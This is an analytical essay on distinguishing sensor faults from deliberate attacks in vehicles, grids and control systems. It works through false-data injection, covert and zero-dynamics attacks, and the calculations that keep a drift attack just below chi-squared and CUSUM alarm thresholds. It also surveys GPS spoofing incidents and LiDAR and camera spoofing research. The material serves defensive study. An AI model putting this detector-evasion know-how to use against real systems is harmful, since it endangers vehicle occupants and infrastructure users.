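Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 random images for each. They varied m from d/4 to d/100. On average, the measured factor was within 10% of √(d/m) in every case. For purely random noise, they showed one example, a photograph for which √d is about 400. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to other kinds of noise and reported that it accurately predicted how deep networks behave. The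 networks in the 2016 tests are old, but the argument depends on the number of dimensions and the flatness of the boundary, not on a particular network design.

A speed sensor gives only one number at a time, so d = 1 and the attacker gains nothing by choosing a direction. The attacker regains the advantage when software adds up readings over time. A robot that calculates its position from ten speed readings a second uses 600 readings in a minute. Suppose each reading is wrong by 0.1 m/s. If the signs are random, the position error after a minute is typically about 25 centimetres, but an attacker who gives every error the same sign can make it 6 metres, which is √600 ≈ 24 times as large.

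A badly calibrated encoder also produces errors that all have the same sign. The √d result compares an attacker with random noise, so it overstates the difference between an attack and a steady bias.

### Byzantine faults: the worst case without intent

Computer scientists developed a theory of worst-case errors that does not require an attacker. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) represents computer components as generals who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. A *Byzantine fault* is a fault in which a component may behave in any way, including sending conflicting information to different recipients.

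Such a fault can happen by accident. In one of Lamport and colleagues' examples, a faulty unit puts a marginal signal on a wire that several processors share, and some processors read it as 0 while others read it as 1. Their algorithms guarantee that the working processors still agree if few enough components are faulty. The guarantee holds whatever the faulty components do, so it also covers malicious behaviour.

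Engineers still have to decide how many faulty components to expect. They can use failure rates for random faults, but for attacks they have to judge how many components one attacker could reach.

Intent also matters when a defence relies on certain errors being unlikely. Lamport and colleagues propose a simple way for processors to sign messages that protects against random malfunctions. The sender multiplies the message M, treated as a number, by a secret odd number K and keeps the remainder after division by P, a power of two. If P is 2³², a malfunctioning processor will produce a valid signature for a given message only about once in four billion tries. But someone who sees one signed message where M is odd can calculate K and then sign anything. For protection against what they call "malicious intelligence", they refer the reader to cryptography. Their example is a working processor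 controlled by someone who wants to disrupt the system, which security engineers now call an insider. Cryptography stops an insider from forging other processors' signatures, but not from signing false data of its own.

### Does intent matter?

If worst-case methods cover every behaviour, engineers may not need a separate theory of attacks. Harirchi and Ozay (2017) take roughly this view in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their method uses a model of the healthy system and bounds on its noise to check whether any combination of states and permitted noise could have produced the recorded commands and readings. If none could, it raises an alarm. They see it as an advantage that engineers need not model each failure, because a system can fail or be attacked in infinitely many ways.

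A one-step version for the LandShark uses the error bounds that Park and colleagues measured. When the left encoder gave 1.80 m/s, its bound of 0.26 put the true speed between 1.54 and 2.06. The right encoder put it between 0.72 and 1.36, and GPS between 0.42 and 1.38. No speed falls within all three ranges, so the readings are abnormal, whether an attack or a fault caused them. If the left encoder gives 1.30 m/s instead, any speed from 1.04 to 1.36 fits all three, and there is no alarm.

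The full method examines longer records because they can reveal errors that don't show in a single step. Harirchi and Ozay call a fault *T-detectable* if no record of T steps could have come from both the healthy system and the faulty one, so the software is certain to catch it within T steps. They acknowledge that only a limited class of faults has this property, and that no method can detect a fault whose records are identical to healthy ones. They suggest that a fault that never produces an abnormal record might not matter much in practice.

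Taheri and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that faults follow physical laws, while an intelligent adversary designs attacks that need not imitate physical decline. They define an attack as undetectable if the readings that reach the control centre are exactly what they would have been without it. A covert attack can meet this definition while the machine heads for an unsafe state. They conclude that engineers must fundamentally extend conventional fault detection.

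Taheri and colleagues' method runs one filter beside the machine and another at the control centre. A physical fault affects both filters in the same way, so a difference between them points to tampering on the network. This relies on the assumption that attackers can reach only the communication channels. If someone spoofs a GPS receiver with a false radio signal, both filters receive the same wrong position, and the method treats the attack as a fault because it distinguishes errors by where they enter the system rather than by intent.

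Harirchi and Ozay are right that one test can catch both faults and attacks, but their remark about faults that never look abnormal does not apply to attacks. A random fault matches the healthy model only by chance, so a harmful fault should rarely match it for long. An attacker who knows the model can look for harmful errors that keep matching it. Intent therefore does not matter for worst-case detection, but it does matter for any claim that undetected errors are rare or harmless.

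### Three hard cases

Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance flying from Roswell to Ruidoso in New Mexico hit a mountain, killing all four people on board. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) records that the US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. Official notices had warned pilots. The crew told the air traffic controller they had lost GPS, and three other aircraft reported the same problem. The control centre asked the military to stop, and the aircraft's position broadcasts soon returned to normal. The crew then said they could see Ruidoso and would land visually. The control centre told the military it could resume jamming, and the aircraft crashed about five minutes later, on a moonless night.

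The cause of the medical plane's crash is still unknown. The Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. Retired airline pilot John Cox argues in ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) that losing GPS should not by itself cause a crash. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, does not expect to publish its final report until 2027.

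Nobody was targeting the aircraft, but the Army may have deliberately jammed civilian GPS receivers to protect them. RNL's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) quotes Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher at the University of Texas who has taken part in tests at the same missile range. Some of those tests involve spoofing, and Humphreys thinks the Army was probably jamming GPS around the range so that civilian aircraft would lose the signal instead of accepting a false one.

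This GPS disruption counts as an attack if an attack is any deliberate disruption of a sensor. To an engineer, it resembles a common-cause dropout, because it affected several aircraft at once, took a known form, and nobody adjusted it to defeat their navigation systems. The defences against shared faults therefore apply, above all a second source of position that does not use GPS.

The second case is a sticker that someone puts on a road sign as a prank. The same sticker, causing the same harm, can be a fault or an attack depending on what the prankster intends. If the prankster wants only to amuse passers-by, a car's misreading of the sign is a fault, since nobody intended it. If the prankster hopes to confuse cars but knows nothing about their software, it is an attack with no model knowledge.

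Knowledge matters more than intent here. Suppose the sticker covers 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels, and the linear classifier spreads its weight evenly across the image. A random pattern must be about 100 D in size to flip the decision, but the best pattern needs only 10 D. A prankster who copies a pattern an expert optimized gets this tenfold advantage without understanding how the pattern works. Engineers therefore need to consider the knowledge that went into the attack, which the person carrying it out may not have.

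Dirt on a camera lens is normally a fault, but it is an attack if a vandal put it there. The image may look the same either way, and the remedy is still to clean the lens or rely on other sensors. The vandal does change the probabilities, for example by smearing mud on every camera on the car in one minute, which takes no knowledge of how the software detects errors. Software that treats dirty lenses as independent events would greatly underestimate the chance of losing all the cameras at once.

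### Failure rates and feasibility ratings

The two threat models also lead to different statements of risk. ISO 26262 grades the hazards of malfunctioning electronics from A to D, according to how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how well the driver could avoid the harm. For grade D, the most demanding, the target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). Three voting sensors that each fail once in 10,000 hours would exceed this limit by a factor of three if their failures were independent, and by a factor of about 500 if 5% of their failures were common to all three.

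Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, analysts rate the feasibility of each attack as high, medium, low or very low. The standard does not set a target rate for attacks. In one of its methods, analysts consider how much time, expertise and equipment the attack takes, how much the attacker must know about the product, and how long the opportunity lasts. These factors overlap with the attack space of Teixeira and colleagues. Knowledge of the product corresponds to K, while equipment and opportunity help determine which channels the attacker can read and change. Analysts then combine feasibility with the harm the attack would do.

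Engineers can multiply the rates of independent failures, but they cannot multiply two "low" ratings of attack feasibility, because an attacker who has worked out how to corrupt one camera may be able to corrupt an identical one with little extra effort. An attack on both cameras may therefore be almost as feasible as an attack on one.

An attack can also become more feasible while the vehicle stays the same, for instance when someone publishes a method or equipment becomes cheaper. An attacker's budget may also buy more than it did a few months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled compromised a hardened simulated company network, not a vehicle, without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing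 cost of the quickest run at about $50.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity management a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. Its list of threats includes false GNSS messages. The regulation does not prescribe a rating scale, and manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet its requirements. They must keep their risk assessments up to date and monitor for attacks on vehicles already on the road.

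## Why a careful attack can pass a fault test

An attacker who knows a system's model can look for harmful errors that still match the model. If the attacker controls enough sensors, they are certain to find some.

### False readings that agree with each other

The simplest proof comes from electricity grids, where a control centre estimates the state of the network from the readings of hundreds of meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter published the proof in 2009 and extended it in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011).

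Their readings follow y = Hx + v, where H does the job of the matrix C in the Kalman filter and v is noise. There are m readings and n unknown quantities in x, with m larger than n. The control centre does not predict the state from the past, but picks the x̂ that best fits the current readings:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW y

Each diagonal entry of the diagonal matrix W is the inverse of one meter's noise variance, so more precise meters get more weight. The residual is r = y − Hx̂, and the software raises an alarm if the size of r exceeds a threshold.

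Now suppose an attacker adds a list of errors a to the readings, and chooses a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(y + Hc) = x̂ + c

because the matrices in front of Hc cancel the H. The new residual is

y + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂ = r

This *false-data injection attack* moves the estimate by c but leaves the residual exactly as it would have been without the attack.

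Two cars on the same road make a small example. One sensor measures the rear car's position x₁, another measures the front car's position x₂, and a radar measures the gap x₂ − x₁. Each has noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The rows of H are [1 0], [0 1] and [−1 1]. Three readings and two unknowns leave one degree of freedom, so the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 6.63. The test value works out as (y₁ − y₂ + y₃)²/3, which is zero when the measured gap matches the two positions. Leaving out the noise, different errors have these effects:

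| Errors added to the three readings (m) | Shift in x₁ (m) | Shift in x₂ (m) | Test value | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 8.33 | Yes |
| 0, 4.4, 0 | 1.47 | 2.93 | 6.45 | No |
| 0, 5, 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | No |
| 0, 500, 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | No |

A lone fault of 5 metres on the second sensor gives a test value of 25/3 and sets off the alarm. The attack (0, 5, 5) equals Hc with c = (0, 5). It moves the estimate of x₂ further than the lone fault does, but the residual is zero because the radar reading agrees with the false position. An attack of this form passes the test at any size. An attacker who controls only the second sensor is much more limited, but can still use the tolerance that the threshold leaves for noise, as in the second row. Liu and colleagues call attacks that exploit this tolerance *generalized* false-data injection.

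Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls more than m − n sensors can always find such an attack. In the example, m − n is 1, so any two of the three sensors are enough. In large systems, an attacker may need far fewer sensors than this rule requires. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, where the rule would require control of more than 800 meters. In most cases, 10 were enough to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity, because each quantity directly affects only a few nearby meters.

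Grid engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings that reinforce one another. But those methods used the same residual check to detect errors, so an attack that leaves the residual unchanged never triggers them.

The attacker needs to know H. Liu and colleagues point out that a grid's layout changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. They add that many meters are in guarded substations, that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that the paper's linear model is inaccurate for large grids. A vehicle's H is probably easier to learn, because it depends mainly on what the sensors measure and where the manufacturer mounted them, which is the same for every vehicle of that model.

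Satellite navigation has the same weakness. In the receiver's linearized equations, distance errors that satisfy a = Hc all fit one wrong position, so RAIM, the receiver's consistency check, cannot detect them. An attacker who spoofs all the satellites at once can produce such errors deliberately, while reflections produce them only by chance.

A defender can rule out exact attacks of this kind by protecting enough sensors that those sensors alone determine the whole state. Hc must then be zero for every protected sensor, which is possible only if c = 0.

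### Attacks on systems that move

The grid test compares readings from a single moment, whereas a Kalman filter also uses a model of how the state changes. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) call the first kind of test a *static monitor* and a test that uses the model over time a *dynamic monitor*. They prove that dynamic monitors are harder to deceive.

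A robot in a corridor might have one sensor for its position and a wheel encoder for its speed. Any combination of position and speed is possible at a single moment, so a static monitor, which checks each moment separately, can't detect any attack. But over time, the position has to change at the measured speed. If an attacker makes the position reading drift from the true position at 1 m/s while the encoder stays correct, the two readings soon contradict each other. To keep them consistent, the attacker must also add 1 m/s to the encoder's reading.

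Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack undetectable if a healthy system could have produced the same readings from some starting state. In a linear system, the difference between the attacked and healthy cases must then be a motion of the state that doesn't appear in any reading. Control theorists call such motions the *zero dynamics* because the output stays at zero. The definition covers both false readings and false commands.

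Teixeira and colleagues report that Mo and Sinopoli identified in 2009 the conditions under which a replay attack on every sensor stays undetected. Teixeira's group tried a harder version on their four water tanks, in which the attacker controlled only one of the two level sensors. The attacker began replaying that sensor's old readings at about 90 seconds, opened the tap of a tank that drains past it at 100 seconds, and closed the tap at 180 seconds, when the tank was empty. The replay continued until about 280 seconds, when the water levels had recovered, and no alarm went off. The attacker had to know the layout of the tanks, because taking water from the wrong one would have changed the level at the sensor the attacker did not control.

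The tanks were running at a constant setting, which makes a replay attack easier. Sensor data recorded from a hovering drone may pass for live data if the drone is still hovering a minute later, but data recorded from a car on a straight road won't match the car's steering commands in a bend.

In a covert attack, the extra movement d(k) from a false command a(k) follows the machine's own equations, and the attacker sets the sensor error to cancel it:

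d(k+1) = A d(k) + B a(k)

e(k) = −C d(k)

The controller receives exactly the readings it expects, wherever the robot has gone. The attacker needs access to every channel, and how well they can hide the effect of their false commands depends on the accuracy of their model of the robot. If they overestimate that effect by 5%, the false position readings will be off by half a metre in the opposite direction when the robot is 10 metres off course.

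A zero-dynamics attack changes only the commands, and every sensor reading is genuine. In Teixeira and colleagues' system, sensors measure the water levels in two lower tanks. Two upper tanks drain into them, and each pump feeds one lower tank and the upper tank on the opposite side. If the attacker slows pump 2, the upper tank it feeds starts to empty, so less water reaches lower tank 1. The attacker compensates by speeding up pump 1, but this also fills the other upper tank, which sends more water into lower tank 2. The attacker then slows pump 2 further to offset the extra water. The levels in the lower tanks stay steady while those in the upper tanks move further and further from normal.

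The false commands in such an attack take the form

a(k) = g νᵏ

where the direction g and the growth factor ν depend on the machine. If ν is smaller than 1 in size, the attack fades away and does little harm. If it is larger, the attack keeps growing. The attacker needs a perfect model of the machine and control of all the commands, but does not have to read any live data. In the experiment, the attack began at about 30 seconds and emptied an upper tank by 55 seconds. The alarm went off only after that, when a pump reached its limit and could no longer follow the attacker's commands.

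A defender can expose a replay attack by adding a secret signal to the commands and checking that the readings respond. But Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that such a signal does not eliminate undetectable attacks, because in a linear system its effect adds to the attack's. They conclude that replay is not the worst case. Taheri and colleagues describe a similar limit for methods that connect extra, constantly changing dynamics to the machine. These methods prevent covert and replay attacks by denying the attacker an accurate model, but they cannot detect zero-dynamics attacks.

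### Slow drift

All these attacks could succeed even with perfectly precise sensors. An attacker with less access can instead exploit the test's tolerance for noise.

Consider a filter that tracks a vehicle's position along one axis, with a gain of 0.2 and ten updates a second. When the sensor is healthy, the residual has a standard deviation of 0.195 metres. The 1% threshold of 6.63 therefore lets through any residual up to √6.63 × 0.195, or 0.50 metres. If an attacker holds the residual at 0.5 metres, just under the threshold, each correction moves the estimate by

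K r = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 m

At ten updates a second the estimate drifts at 1 m/s, and after a minute it is 60 metres from the truth.

A constant bias would move the estimate much less. If the attacker added 0.5 metres to every reading, the estimate would move by 0.5 metres in total and the residual would shrink to zero. To keep the residual at 0.5, the attacker has to move the false readings away from the truth as fast as the estimate follows. This requires knowing the filter's current prediction, which takes a model of the filter and access to its data. An attacker who can only guess the prediction must leave a margin for error and move the readings more slowly.

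Murguia and Ruths show what this does to the filter. Normally, an error in the estimate also appears in the residual, and the correction step reduces it. Under their attack the residual no longer depends on the true state, so nothing reduces the error except the machine's own tendency to settle. For a single quantity, the error d in the estimate follows

d(k+1) = A d(k) + K r

If A is 0.9, as it might be for a temperature that returns to normal, the error in this example levels off at 1 unit. The error provably stays bounded whenever every part of the state decays in this way. For a vehicle's position, A is 1 because the vehicle doesn't drift back to where it started, so the error has no limit.

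The one clue to the attack is that the false alarms stop. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate that runs ten times a second should produce about six false alarms a minute. A healthy system would go a whole minute without one only about once in 400 minutes. But an attacker who knows this can let the alarm go off at its usual rate. Murguia and Ruths mention other researchers' work on attacks that leave the alarm rate almost unchanged.

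### What a cumulative-sum test adds

The chi-squared test is *memoryless*: it checks each residual on its own. A residual of at least +0.5 metres occurs by chance about once in 200 healthy readings. Ten in a row would occur by chance less than once in 10²² tries, yet the test accepts all ten.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) catches such a run. With the LandShark encoder's settings, b = 2 and an alarm threshold of 20, an attack that holds the test value z at 6.57 adds 4.57 to the sum at each step. This sets off the alarm at the fifth step, when the estimate is off by about half a metre.

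An attacker who knows about the cumulative sum can adapt. The best approach is to use up the whole threshold in one large first step and then hold z at exactly b, so that the sum stays where it is. For the vehicle's filter, the most an undetected attacker can do is:

| Test | First step (m) | Steady drift afterwards (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, threshold 6.63 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Memoryless, threshold 17.6 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
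| CUSUM, b = 2, threshold 20 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| CUSUM, b = 2, threshold 40 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

A CUSUM slows the drift but never stops it, and the estimate can still move by 33 metres in a minute. The CUSUM's more important advantage is that raising its threshold to reduce false alarms gives the attacker only a slightly larger first step. Raising the memoryless test's threshold to 17.6 reduces false alarms from one every ten seconds to one an hour, but lets the attacker move the estimate 60% faster.

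Lowering b reduces the undetected drift, but not below 0.39 m/s in this example, because with one reading b must exceed 1 to keep the sum from growing in a healthy system. A test that kept the sign of each residual could be better at detecting a steady push in one direction, since healthy residuals average zero. However, it would also react to small calibration errors, which are common and mostly harmless.

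For any system whose error stays bounded, Murguia and Ruths find that the bound on the lasting error under the chi-squared test is √(α/b) times the bound under the CUSUM, where α is the chi-squared threshold. They say this makes the chi-squared bound at least twice as large for two sensors and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but their formula gives ratios of 1.5 to 2.1. In their simulation of a chemical reactor, the ratio was 1.28. They also point out that an attacker must know the current value of the sum to make the large first step safely, and can calculate it only from a complete record of past readings.

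### Does staying hidden limit the damage?

An attacker who must stay below an alarm threshold can do less damage than one who ignores it, so a test may still be worth having even if it never detects a careful attack.

*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) proposes a defence in which an attack counts as *effective* only if it raises the average squared error of the estimate above its normal level by more than a chosen margin. In the introductory example, three noisy sensors measure the same quantity and an attacker controls one of them. The software looks for a pair of sensors whose readings stay consistent, over a long period, with an estimate based on that pair alone. The two uncorrupted sensors form such a pair. If a pair that includes the corrupted sensor also passes, the attack can do little harm, because any large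 error would conflict with the uncorrupted sensor's readings. Mishra and colleagues prove that their method achieves the smallest error that any method could guarantee against this attacker.

The argument depends on uncorrupted sensors whose readings would conflict with the attack. In the example of the two cars, the attack (0, 5, 5) corrupts two of three sensors and leaves no reading that conflicts with it. The drifting filter had only one position sensor. Mishra and colleagues also assume that the attacker always corrupts the same set of sensors, which gives the software time to collect evidence.

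Engineers need a way to measure how much damage hidden attacks can do. Detectors are usually measured by the share of attacks they catch at a given false-alarm rate. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues argue in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016) that this measure is useless against an adaptive attacker, because the attacker will always choose an attack that the detector misses, and every detector will then have a detection rate of zero.

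They propose a graph with two axes instead. The horizontal axis shows the average time between false alarms, which engineers can measure by running the system without an attack. The vertical axis shows the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause. Each threshold gives one point, and a lower curve means a better detector. On this graph, the memoryless test of the vehicle's position has one point at 10 seconds and 1.0 m/s, and another at an hour and 1.6 m/s.

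Urbina and colleagues tried this on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one stage, a pump adds acid to keep the water near pH 7, and a pH below 5 would damage the filters. They began with simple attacks, such as reporting a high pH so that the pump kept running. A CUSUM with a simple linear model of the process caught every one, so a test using only these attacks would have given the detector a perfect score. Then they designed attacks to stay just below the CUSUM's threshold. Even with a more detailed linear model, the attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. With the best nonlinear model, the attacker needed more than five minutes, but no model prevented the attack.

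The results were better for a water tank, where the physics is simple and the model accurate. To make the tank overflow, an attacker had to report a level 0.3 metres below the real one. The researchers tested 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. With a memoryless test, the attacker could cause an overflow unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. A CUSUM could prevent an overflow with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That interval is rough because the run without attacks lasted eight hours and would have contained only about three false alarms.

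The CUSUM also did better than memoryless tests on data recorded at a large American water facility and in a simulated power grid, except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds. Yet most of the earlier studies that Urbina and colleagues surveyed had used memoryless tests. The choice of model also mattered. In the simulated grid, a model that included the control commands limited the attacker about ten times better than one based only on past readings. At the water facility, a model of two closely related signals did better than a model of one, as long as the attacker controlled only one of them.

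The controller can limit some attacks. In the grid simulation, a controller that responded to accumulated error eventually cancelled the effect of false commands, although the deviation could be large in the meantime. It did not protect against false sensor readings, because a wrong measurement makes a controller steer towards the wrong target.

Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks can move the machine's state without limit while the residual stays at zero. This can happen if the attacker controls every sensor and command, or if the machine has unstable zero dynamics.

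Even a limited drift rate may be too high for a vehicle. In the water tank, a careful attacker needed many minutes to gain 30 centimetres, which leaves time for a person to check the level. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. At the drift rates in the table, the position estimate could be wrong by that much after 0.9 seconds with the memoryless test at its lower threshold, and after 1.4 seconds with the CUSUM at a threshold of 20. The attacker's need to stay undetected would limit the damage only if another source, such as a camera tracking the lane markings, contradicted the estimate within about that time.

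## What attacks on real sensors and vehicles have achieved

The filter in the drift example accepted any false reading the attacker sent. On a real road, an attacker has to get a false signal into a moving sensor and keep it there. The error then has to get through the rest of the vehicle's software before it affects the steering or the brakes.

Evidence that attacks can affect real sensors and vehicles comes in three grades. *Field* evidence comes from attacks outside research that affected somebody's equipment, though the details are often unclear. In *hardware tests*, researchers attack real sensors or vehicles under conditions they choose. In *simulation and replay*, software adds errors to an artificial scene or to recorded sensor data. Engineers can learn from a replay what the vehicle's software would do with the errors, but not whether anyone could produce them on a road.

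### Field incidents

Most of the field evidence concerns satellite navigation. Cockfield (2026) points out in *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale* that the satellites are about 20,000 km away, so their signals are very weak when they arrive. A transmitter on the ground can drown out or imitate these signals for every receiver in range, so the attacker does not have to aim at a particular vehicle.

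The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 57 a day, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. A separate workgroup estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month, or more than 1,300 a day. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one event can affect many flights and some events probably go unreported. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, cites independent websites for a more current rate of thousands of aircraft jamming cases and hundreds of spoofing incidents a day.

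These counts measure disruption, not harm. The New Mexico air ambulance crashed after military jamming, but investigators have not established the cause. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from the US government's audit office (GAO), describes attacks that delayed flights and put safety at risk. Those attacks hit aviation's communication systems, so they provide little evidence about attacks on navigation.

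At sea, *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (RNTF, 2026) reports that Georgia Tech researchers studied 367,000 ships and identified 22 spoofing hot spots. RNTF, a US foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, opens its account with the grounding of the ship MSC Antonia off Jeddah in May 2025. A grounding can have several causes, so this one is weaker evidence than the hot spots. The problem also occurs outside conflict zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a night in January 2026 when seven ships approaching Long Beach made radio calls.

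Thieves use false positions to hide stolen freight. An industry association quoted in RF Design's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Targets Trucking* calls GPS spoofing a "prevalent technique" in the cargo crime of 2025. The thieves who have taken more than $100 million of data-centre equipment in the United States since June 2026 mostly relied on hacked accounts to bid for real shipments, according to an NBC News investigation that Ars Technica summarized and RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) excerpted. The report mentions false tracking coordinates in only one of the largest thefts, so most of the $100 million is not evidence about spoofing.

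In such a theft, the false position misleads the company tracking the truck on a screen, but the driver can still see the road. A driverless truck that used the same false position to steer would have no driver to correct it.

Ukraine defends itself against Russian drones and missiles with a system called Lima, which diverts them by jamming and spoofing satellite navigation. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They're in Peru* (2026) excerpts a New York Times article by two reporters who were following a car to see the system's antennas when the car's own navigation placed it in Lima, Peru, more than 12,000 km away. RNTF warns that governments at war sometimes spread misinformation about such systems, so claims about how many weapons Lima has diverted deserve more caution than the reporters' first-hand account of the car.

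A false position in Peru isn't stealthy, because even the simplest residual test would reject a car's jump across an ocean between two readings. But rejecting a false position does not supply the true one, so a drone with no other way to navigate is lost whether or not it detects the attack.

None of these incidents involved the LiDAR or cameras of a self-driving car. That is only weak evidence that nobody has attacked them, because a crash caused by a careful attack could easily look like one caused by an ordinary perception failure.

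### Hardware tests on LiDAR and cameras

An attacker can add false points to a LiDAR scan that may look like a car or a wall, or mask the real returns so that an object disappears. Both attacks have worked in hardware tests, but for years the tests mostly took place at low speed or short range. Zhang and colleagues report that faking an object within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR remains difficult. A nearby object should return a dense cloud of points, but an attacker can control only a limited number of points over a narrow angle. Newer LiDARs also vary the timing of their pulses or mark each pulse with a pattern so they can reject light they did not send.

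In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) attacked a real car travelling at 60 km/h from up to 110 metres away. Their removal attack, which hides objects from the LiDAR, succeeded 96% of the time and kept working until the car was 20 metres away, about its braking distance. It also worked against LiDARs that mark their pulses, provided the attacker knew something about the timing of the scan. This is the strongest hardware result on LiDAR described here, and it weakens the argument that a moving car is too hard to hit. However, the result applies to hiding objects, and faking a nearby one is still difficult.

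Attacks on cameras have used printed patterns, projected images or bright light to make detectors miss vehicles and misread signs. The camera's view of a printed pattern changes as the car moves, so attackers optimize the pattern over many distances, angles and lighting conditions. Sound can also blur a camera's image by disturbing the motion sensors that stabilize it, but the source has to be close and well aligned, and background noise or a different mounting can spoil the effect.

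Attackers can fool sensors with ordinary-looking objects, without sending any false signal. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which researchers used objects to hide an obstacle from certain LiDARs at distances as short as 5 metres, although the attack grew weaker as the obstacle came closer. Other researchers designed a single object that both a camera and a LiDAR failed to detect. Sensor fusion can't correct this error by comparing the two sensors, because both miss the object.

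### Results from recorded data

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) presented FusionRipper, the best-known attack on fused localization. A self-driving car usually estimates its position by combining GNSS with inertial sensors and LiDAR scans matched to a map, so a false GNSS position normally has little influence. In FusionRipper, the attacker waits until the other sources become uncertain, then uses false GNSS signals to push the estimated position off course.

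The Kalman gain explains why waiting helps. Suppose the car knows its sideways position to within 0.1 metres (one standard deviation) without GNSS, and GNSS is accurate to 0.5 metres. The two precisions are 100 and 4, so GNSS has a weight of 4/104, or about 4%. If the LiDAR then fails to match the map for a while and the uncertainty grows to 1 metre, the precisions are 1 and 4, and the weight of GNSS rises to 80%. The alarm becomes more tolerant at the same time, because it scales each residual by its expected spread:

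| Uncertainty without GNSS | Weight of GNSS | Largest residual that passes | Largest shift in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 4% | 1.3 m | 0.05 m |
| 1 m | 80% | 2.9 m | 2.3 m |

With the threshold of 6.63, a tenfold increase in uncertainty lets the attacker move the estimate about 45 times as far in one step. The filter is behaving correctly, because it has no better source to rely on than GNSS.

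Shen and colleagues replayed real driving data and found attack settings that, within two minutes, shifted the car's estimated position far enough to take it off the road in at least 97% of attempts. Later work, including *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), returned to the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues consider having to spoof continuously the main obstacle to using such attacks in practice. They also note that precision is often limited to metres because of noise and because the attacker rarely knows the target's exact equipment.

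Delaying genuine sensor data can do as much damage as forging it. The DejaVu attack (2025) delays data on the vehicle's internal network, so that the fusion software combines a camera image with an older LiDAR scan. On recorded data, a delay of one LiDAR scan reduced a standard measure of car-detection accuracy by up to 88.5%. At ten scans a second, a car approaching at 20 m/s moves 2 metres between scans, which can be enough for the detector to put it in the wrong place. The attacker needs access to the internal network, which someone outside the car with a laser or a radio does not have.

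### Why fooling a component often does no harm

A missed car in a recording cannot cause a crash. To find out which attacks could, Zhang and colleagues worked through 121 papers and drew an *error propagation graph* for each attack. Each graph starts with the physical attack, continues through the errors it causes in the software, and ends with a consequence such as hard braking or a collision. Every step has a condition, for example that the LiDAR must dominate the fusion. Each error also has attributes that determine whether it can meet the next condition:

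- *precision*, how well the attacker controls the error
- *continuity*, how reliably the error persists from frame to frame
- *intensity*, how far it exceeds an ordinary fault
- distance, how close to the vehicle the error appears.

Further attributes record whether the vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time.

The most direct way for a LiDAR attack to cause hard braking is to create a ghost car very close ahead, but current attacks struggle to do this. It is more practical to create a moving ghost at medium range and keep it there for many frames. The tracking software then tracks it as a real car, the prediction module extends its path into the victim's lane, and the planner brakes to avoid a collision predicted a few seconds later.

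Two experts drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. Fifteen security researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but the treatment of uncertainty scored only 53%. The graphs are therefore more useful for finding where an attack could fail than for estimating how often it would.

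Six of the survey's eight findings explain why attacks fail. One reason is sensor fusion, because the camera may still detect an object that vanishes from the LiDAR data. Of the 59 attacks on detection or localization, researchers had tested only 4 against a system with fusion. The other 55 may still work on a car that combines sensors, but their published success rates do not apply to it.

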